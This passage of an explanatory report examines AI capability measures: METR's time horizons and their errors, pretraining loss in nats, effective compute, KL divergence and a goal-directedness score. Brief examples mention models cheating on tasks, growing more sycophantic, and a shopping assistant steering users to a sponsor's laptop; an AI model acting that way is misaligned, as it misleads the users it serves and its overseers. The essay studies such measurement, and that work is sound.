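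To time a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is (1 × 2 × 8)^(1/3), or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary mean is about 3.7 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

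METR then runs the model on each task several times (six on its methods page, typically eight in a note from March 2026). Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. Finally, software fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic curve. The software fits h and β separately for each AI model. This resembles the two-parameter model of test questions, with the logarithm of human time replacing an estimated difficulty. However, the slope β belongs to the AI model instead of the test question. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β), which is a half if β = 1 and about two-thirds if β = 0.6.

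To find the horizon at another success rate p, we set P equal to p and solve for t:

(t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, so t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is a quarter. The table shows the results for a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 seconds |

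The flatter slope is realistic. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.6.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its January 2026 note estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

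### What an hour on this scale means

The January note defines a model's horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that the model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who made the previous repairs would understand.

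The 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and completed the rest on some runs but not others. Rerunning it would therefore help with only some of its failures. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. They would expect about 60 per cent if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent.

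METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. Someone who already knows the code would usually finish sooner.

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share the chart of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The January note rejects the simplest version of that inference. A company can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the remaining human effort, because a model that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

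### How large the errors are

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A contributor to the original paper, who also wrote the January note, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

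METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its own data and refitting the curve. The intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite but leave out several other sources of error. The first six rows of the table come from METR's notes of January and March 2026. The last comes from ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

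| Source of error or choice of method | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models; anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Using the ordinary mean of human times | About 25% higher |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
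| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep slopes | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28 to 47% higher |

The mistaken penalty was a regularisation term, which analysts often add to stop a fit from reaching extreme values. It made every curve slightly too flat. METR removed its effect on 3 March 2026.

Even without the penalty, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, because a curve steep enough to fit the hard tasks would predict almost certain success on the easy ones. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the long end of the curve, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from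 12 hours to 9.

Giving all AI models the same slope is one way to limit the problem. In METR's tests, that version predicted results on left-out task families better than any other, and it gives an estimate of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to prefer the 8-hour estimate to the 12-hour one, though both are well inside the published interval.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Taking the geometric mean of four successful attempts would reduce the factor for attempts to about 1.65. Noise matters most at the top of the range, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. To see how much this might raise the horizons, METR added as much noise again to the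 task lengths. Opus 4.6's horizon usually rose, with results ranging from no change to a 150 per cent increase, so METR's correction for noise is only a rough guide.

A few tasks can also change the result. Most of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks comes from the five machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But a developer could exploit the small number of tasks to get a higher score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only six tasks between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and suggests training on such contests to lengthen a model's horizon.

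When a model completes nearly every task, the data put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements over 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme case, using different benchmarks and no written reasoning before the answer. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and its estimated horizon was 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to infinity.

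### Tasks where the hours do not carry over

Tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, depending on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software might manage only one to three minutes of visual computer use. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These horizons are still usable if whoever quotes them names the kind of work.

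A worse problem arises when human time doesn't predict success at all. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with models' success, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes. METR doesn't explain this in its January note. The reason may be that price is a poor guide to hours, or that hours are a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian mention two more cases in which human time predicted success poorly: METR's own attempt with video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant work.

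The formula gives absurd results when success hardly depends on task length, because β is then close to zero. With β = 0.1 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 80% horizon is about a hundredth of a second. The model may still be useful, and some tasks may still be harder for it than others, but a number of hours no longer describes what it can do.

Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubts that time measures difficulty even for people. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. This example is a good reason not to measure all human effort on a single time scale, but a weaker objection to using time for software tasks, where it predicts success well overall. Readers of the post replied that AI systems have different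 limits from people, so a useful measure of AI needn't explain what made Shannon exceptional.

### Harder tasks and tasks that need judgement

Scholl also objects that METR's tasks all have precise goals that software can check. Developers can train models directly on such problems, so models may be unusually good at them. For many important problems, such as choosing a research direction, nobody can write such a test in advance.

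METR's first enlargement of its suite did not address this objection. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became narrower, and the long-run doubling time was 196 days, within the six to seven months METR had reported before. Expanding the suite further would take a lot of work. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post calling for longer tasks, wrote that collecting even the incomplete human times in the existing suite had taken several researcher-years.

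The update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach 27 hours. That is about three and a half working days, though Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the longest tasks as about a work week. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

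The 3.6-month doubling time is only slightly shorter than the roughly four months that press accounts give for the earlier chart, but the pace is nearly double METR's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Going from there to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than one every 3.6 months but much faster than the long-run trend.

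The old and new suites also differ in the quality of their human times. People had been timed completing about seven in ten of the old tasks, but Faisal reports that the new suite's times are mostly estimates of how long the work would take. The new tasks are hard enough to measure stronger models, which the old ones no longer were, but the 27-hour figure is based largely on those estimates.

The results for judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers might use, and staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs did show some progress. They were "borderline above the bar", while every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier.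 These grades rank the models but don't measure how many hours of human judgement a model can replace, and METR has only a few such tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

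Naam's comparison uses horizons extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured ones, and 80% horizons are sensitive to faulty tasks. Suppose 15 per cent of the jobs that employees give a model are impossible, because a password is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80 per cent of all jobs, the model would need to succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones. If its 50% horizon on the possible jobs is 4 hours and β is 0.6, including the impossible jobs cuts its 80% horizon from 24 minutes to 2.4 minutes. Impossible jobs could therefore explain much of the gap, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. They wouldn't explain every poor result at work, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

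### Hours or doublings

Even if the human times were perfect and the tasks representative, it would be unclear whether equal gains in hours are equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about big leaps or exponential progress need an interval scale, and that AI capability has none. Lewis objects to time horizons because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. If so, an exponentially growing horizon could reflect steady growth in ability, and the logarithm of the horizon may be the better scale.

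Working time can grow exponentially with difficulty, as it does with a combination lock. At one try per second, someone needs up to 17 minutes to open a lock with three digits, 2.8 hours for one with four and 28 hours for one with five. If each digit is one step of difficulty, every step multiplies the time by ten. Painting a fence twice as long, by contrast, takes twice the time but is hardly more difficult. METR excludes tasks that people can easily split into independent pieces, so its long tasks should be less like painting a fence than most long jobs are.

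How large recent progress looks depends on the scale. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 (after METR corrected its method) and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore larger in minutes than the increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but much smaller as a ratio.

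| | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 4 → 293 minutes | 293 → 719 minutes |
| Gain in minutes | 289 | 426 |
| Gain in doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 |

The step to Opus 4.6 was about one and a half times as large as the gain over the previous two and a half years when measured in minutes, but about a fifth as large when measured in doublings.

In METR's curve, for a fixed β, doubling the horizon h multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, whether h rises from 1 hour to 2 or from 10 to 20. METR also plots horizons on a logarithmic axis. Lewis's objection therefore applies mainly to people who read the hours as amounts of ability. It leaves open whether doublings are equal steps in ability, which depends on whether difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

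Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve whose slope could vary, and fitted it to all the models at once. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results for left-out task families better than METR's straight line by all 12 measures they used, mostly because it did better for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

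This changes the comparison of the Opus models again. About 2.9 of the 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 lie between 4 and 30 minutes, where doublings were easy to achieve. If we ignore those, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about two-fifths of the earlier gain, whereas in minutes it is larger than the earlier gain.

The same analysis also supports the logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability in log-odds, without converting it to human time. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. They matched METR's figures more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to work better as a chart of ability in log-odds than of literal task lengths.

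That wouldn't satisfy Lewis completely, because intervals in log-odds depend on the choice of link function, as with the ECI. There is also reason to expect the logarithm to fail eventually. An AI that could do everything people can, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon and an infinite log-horizon, even though it might be only slightly more able than a model with a finite horizon. Doublings would therefore have to become easier at some point. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason for the straight line to continue for longer tasks. On this evidence, doublings are a reasonable unit for software work that takes people between about half an hour and several hours, but using them beyond that range is an assumption.

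### Whether the trend is safer than the values

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the horizon of any particular model. In its January note, METR names two results as most important: the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and the forecast that horizons would reach 167 hours (a month of human work) in 2030.

The arithmetic supports this for many kinds of error. If every human time is too long by a factor c, each horizon becomes c × h, and

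log(c × h) = log c + log h.

The whole line on the chart moves up by the same amount, and the doubling time doesn't change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. If the one-hour horizon of March 2025 was right but METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, the best current horizon would be 13.5 hours, not 27, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2. METR's Tom Cunningham warned, according to the January note, that poor estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, and the new suite relies on such estimates even more. If METR instead gave harder tasks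 to stronger professionals, their times would be too short, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, by September 2027 rather than in 2030. A further change in the rate could affect forecasts even more. In one forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing the assumption about how quickly doublings become easier can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. METR also warns against reading too much into horizons of months or years, because most human projects of that length involve working with other people, and its tasks don't.

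One commenter on Scholl's post defended the trend as a regularity that needs no theory of difficulty, and noted that it was similar for messier and tidier tasks. That is a fair defence of forecasts about tasks like METR's, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because a straight line on a chart of log human time doesn't show that equal steps on the chart are equal gains in ability. The line also doesn't show that the doubling time applies outside the benchmark. If real work were harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, horizons at work would be shorter but would double just as fast. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether the trend holds in ordinary work, but a longer record of this kind could.

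## Bits and nats as units of prediction and goal-directedness

METR's hours depend on human completion times, which are noisy and, for the longest tasks, mostly estimates. The *nat* and the *bit*, two units from information theory, need no human baseline. Both measure how surprising an event is to someone who had to predict it. They suit language models because in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text and adjusts itself to guess better.

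### From surprise to bits per byte

To score one prediction, we give the model "I really like" and look up the probability p that it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". This example comes from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss on that token is −ln p. If p is a quarter, the loss is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits if we take the logarithm to base 2. One nat is 1.44 bits. The average over the n tokens of a test text is the *log-loss*, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity:

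L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it), summed over the n tokens.

*Perplexity* is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens.

These are the same bits that make up a computer file. A compression program can use the model's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, and the compressed text then takes up almost exactly the model's total loss in bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that Chinchilla 70B, a model that learned mainly from text, could compress patches of images to 43.4 per cent of their raw size and speech recordings to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, 30.3. (These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs.)

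Log-loss therefore meets the requirements for a formal unit. A bit has a definite size, so each bit saved shortens the compressed file by the same amount whether the loss is high or low. Two laboratories that run the same model on the same text will get the same total. Log-loss also has a true zero at perfect prediction, although no model can reach it on text that is partly unpredictable.

Loss *per token* is harder to compare because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The example below compares two invented models on the same 4,500-byte text.

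| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.7 nats |
| Average length of a token | 4.5 bytes | 3.6 bytes |
| Tokens in the text | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Total loss | 2,000 nats | 2,125 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but model A predicts the text better. To get bits per byte, we divide the loss per token by the bytes per token, and then by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. This removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the result still depends on the text. Computer code, for example, is easier to predict than poetry because it is full of stock phrases. Bits per byte can also mislead across languages, since a Hindi letter usually takes three bytes and an English one takes one.

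### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers have usually kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure developers could share. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

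Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 3 per cent longer, a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. That would obscure more than a year of progress at the earlier rate and make the first line too flat. But it couldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is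 small.

Even if the bend is real, it may be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the average over a longer period is a better guide than the rate since February. METR's two lines average about 0.055 a year over the three years to November 2026, which is two and a half times the earlier rate rather than seven times. gw offers this account only as a baseline for judging other explanations, but it fits the date of the bend well.

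Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. oaoage (2026), in *Anthropic の研究*, says that the slopes are comparable too, which seems too strong. If one company's tokens were twice as long as the other's, its loss per token would be twice as high and fall twice as fast, but a bend in the curve would appear on the same date in either unit.

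### Loss restated as compute

A fall of 0.15 nats means little to most people, so researchers often convert it into the extra computation that would have produced it. In many series of training runs, loss falls with training compute C roughly as

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where A and α are constants and E is the floor, the part of the text that no amount of training would make predictable. Solving for C, a fall in loss from L₁ to L₂ is worth as much as multiplying the compute by

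((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α).

The result is the *effective compute*, the amount of compute that the old training method would have needed to reach the new loss. It increases with better methods as well as bigger computers.

The formula also shows why the steep fall in 2026 surprised people. With E = 0.5 and α = 0.1 (invented values), reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.85 takes 3.8 times the compute, but reducing it from 0.80 to 0.75 takes 6.2 times. If compute grew by the same factor every year, loss would fall by less each year.

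The answer depends heavily on the floor, E. For the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, again with α = 0.1, the formula gives a factor of 6 if E is 0, 95 if E is 0.5, and about 750 if E is 0.6. A developer can narrow this range by fitting E and α to its own training runs, but outsiders can't do this for OpenAI's curve. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one difficulty of using perplexity.

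Compute can also serve as the unit. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed on the blog Windows on Theory that the "local unit of intelligence" for language models is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He compared it to a local currency, which measures wealth tolerably well within one country at one time. In his view, more training compute means more intelligence among models that share an architecture and follow current best practice. He did not intend the unit for ranking people, elephants and GPT-4 on one scale. Barak accepted that fine-tuning makes models much more useful, but he credited pretraining with over 99.9 per cent of their intelligence because it accounted for at least that share of the training steps.

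FLOPs have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but they measure what goes into a model. A better training method gets more from the same number of FLOPs, which is why Barak limited the claim to one paradigm. The effect of a tenfold increase has to be estimated from results. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute raises a model by about one human standard deviation on exams, "with big error bars". The estimate rests partly on GPT-4, which did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Applied to the factors above, the estimate would equate the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 with a gain of 0.8 to 2.9 standard deviations.

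### Predicting better and being more able

Lewis accepts that prediction error has real units, but compares it to reaction time in people. Reaction time has a true zero and correlates weakly with general intelligence, but nobody thinks that someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever. Vocabulary size has the same problem, because going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves someone's command of a language more than going from 30,000 to 31,000. Lewis separates two steps, one from a reading to the quantity measured and another from that quantity to what people care about. Log-loss does well on the first step but can fail on the second.

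In contrast, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that average benchmark scores across a range of language models lay close to a straight line when plotted against bits per character. Loss was therefore a good predictor of scores for models of that period, but this doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because equal steps in benchmark scores may not be equal steps in ability either.

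More recent models raise a worse problem, because loss doesn't rank them correctly. The table gives OpenAI's losses, as oaoage reports them, next to scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Barak wrote before reasoning models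 existed, and these results count against giving pretraining almost all the credit.

The two kinds of measure also diverge in 2026, when OpenAI's losses depart from their earlier trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log-loss scores one prediction at a time, while on many benchmarks a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

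These gaps matter because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that developers could change the measured perplexity through their choice of training data or test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several, but think developers could game them. For example, they suggest that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives these tokens such low probability that each adds 20 nats of loss. The model's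 average loss then rises by 0.1 nats per token, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How far one model has moved from another

Nats can also measure a change in behaviour. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a model gives reply y to prompt x before fine-tuning, and P(y | x) the probability afterwards. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y | x) · ln( P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ), summed over all replies y.

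To estimate the KL divergence of a new model from an old one on a given prompt, an evaluator samples replies from the new model, computes each reply's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. The result estimates the average number of extra nats needed to encode the new model's replies with the old model's probabilities. The divergence is zero only if the two models behave identically on that prompt. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward during reinforcement learning to stop the model drifting too far from where it started.

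KL divergence measures the amount of change but not its direction or importance. Suppose a model agrees with a user's opinion half the time before fine-tuning and 80 per cent of the time afterwards. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.19 nats. It would also be 0.19 if agreement had fallen to 20 per cent, so you can't tell from the number whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

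A serious change in behaviour can also produce only a small divergence. If a model used to write "colour" and "color" equally often and now always writes "color", each use of the word adds 0.69 nats to the divergence. If the share of dangerous requests the model helps with rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the divergence is only 0.014 nats per request, about a fiftieth as much. An evaluator who wants to know whether fine-tuning did harm still has to define the harm and count how often it occurs.

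The order of the models also matters. Swapping P and Q in the sycophancy example gives 0.22 nats instead of 0.19, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If the new model can give a reply that the old one could not, the divergence is infinite, however rare the reply.

### Goal-directedness in nats

People call a system goal-directed when they can predict what it does by supposing that it wants something. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea as *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal, represented by a *utility function* U that assigns a value to each outcome.

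A utility function doesn't predict actions by itself, because a system may pursue a goal well or badly. For each level of average utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random way of acting that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single choice, these ways of acting have the form

π*(a) ∝ e^(βU(a)),

where β can be any number. A large positive β means nearly always choosing the best option, zero means choosing at random, and a large negative β means nearly always choosing the worst. If the system really chooses action a with probability π(a), and there are n options, then

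MEG = max over β of Σ π(a) · [ ln π*(a) − ln(1/n) ], summed over the options a.

The bracketed term compares two predictions of the same action, one based on the supposed goal and one based on blind guessing. For a series of choices, the total is the sum of these terms.

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two laptops, and U is 1 for the sponsor's laptop and 0 for its rival. If the assistant recommends the sponsor's laptop 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β gives that choice a probability of 0.9. The average log-probability of the assistant's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. Guessing with equal probability gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.37 nats. An assistant that always recommends the sponsor's laptop scores 0.69 nats (exactly one bit), and one that recommends each laptop half the time scores zero.

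With three laptops, the choice of goal matters more. Suppose the assistant recommends A half the time, B half the time and C never.

| Supposed goal | Best prediction for A, B, C | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Sell A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.06 nats |
| Sell A or B | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.41 nats |
| Sell C | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.41 nats |

MEG allows a negative β, so it is equally high for a system that pursues a goal and one that avoids it. This explains the last row, which looks wrong because the assistant never recommends C. An evaluator can separate the two cases by checking whether the system achieves more utility than random choice would. Adding the same constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by the same non-zero number, leaves MEG unchanged. If the system's actions can't affect the utility, MEG is zero.

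For a single decision, MEG also equals the difference between two KL divergences, KL(π ‖ chance) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first measures how far the behaviour is from random, and the second measures how much of that distance the supposed goal leaves unexplained.

A high score doesn't show that the system has the goal in question. If the sponsor's laptop is also the better one, "serve the customer" predicts the recommendations exactly as well as "serve the sponsor". Only cases where the sponsor's laptop is worse can distinguish the two goals. A low score doesn't rule out a goal either, because MEG allows for random errors but not for systematic ones. An assistant with a strong goal of selling the sponsor's laptop would score zero if it mistook the rival for it half the time.

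When the goal is unknown, an evaluator can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. The set has to exclude some functions, because otherwise it would contain one that rewards exactly what the system does, and anything that acts predictably would get the maximum score.

Applying the measure to language models adds practical difficulties. The maximum score for a choice among n options is ln n nats, so a model that picks one of four tools can score at most 1.39 nats each time, while one that picks from 100,000 tokens can score up to 11.5. Scores also grow with the number of choices made, so they are comparable only on the same task with the same options. For a series of choices, the evaluator has to know how each action affects later utility, which is feasible in a small simulated world but not in an open-ended conversation.

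*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and criticises attempts to find goals in a model's internal workings. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents. Its claim about measurement seems too strong for MEG with a stated utility function. Two evaluators who agree on the goal, the options and the environment will get the same number, just as two who agree on the prompts, settings and labelling guide can reproduce a refusal rate. The objection has more force when the goal is unknown, because the score then depends on which goals the evaluator included.

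## Scales for what a model can do and tends to do

A MEG score, like a refusal rate, describes behaviour under one set of conditions. An assistant that recommends the sponsor's laptop 90 per cent of the time might do so much less often if the rival laptop cost half as much. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should instead measure how behaviour changes with the conditions, because that is what words like "capable" and "honest" refer to.

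### Fragile glasses and risky models

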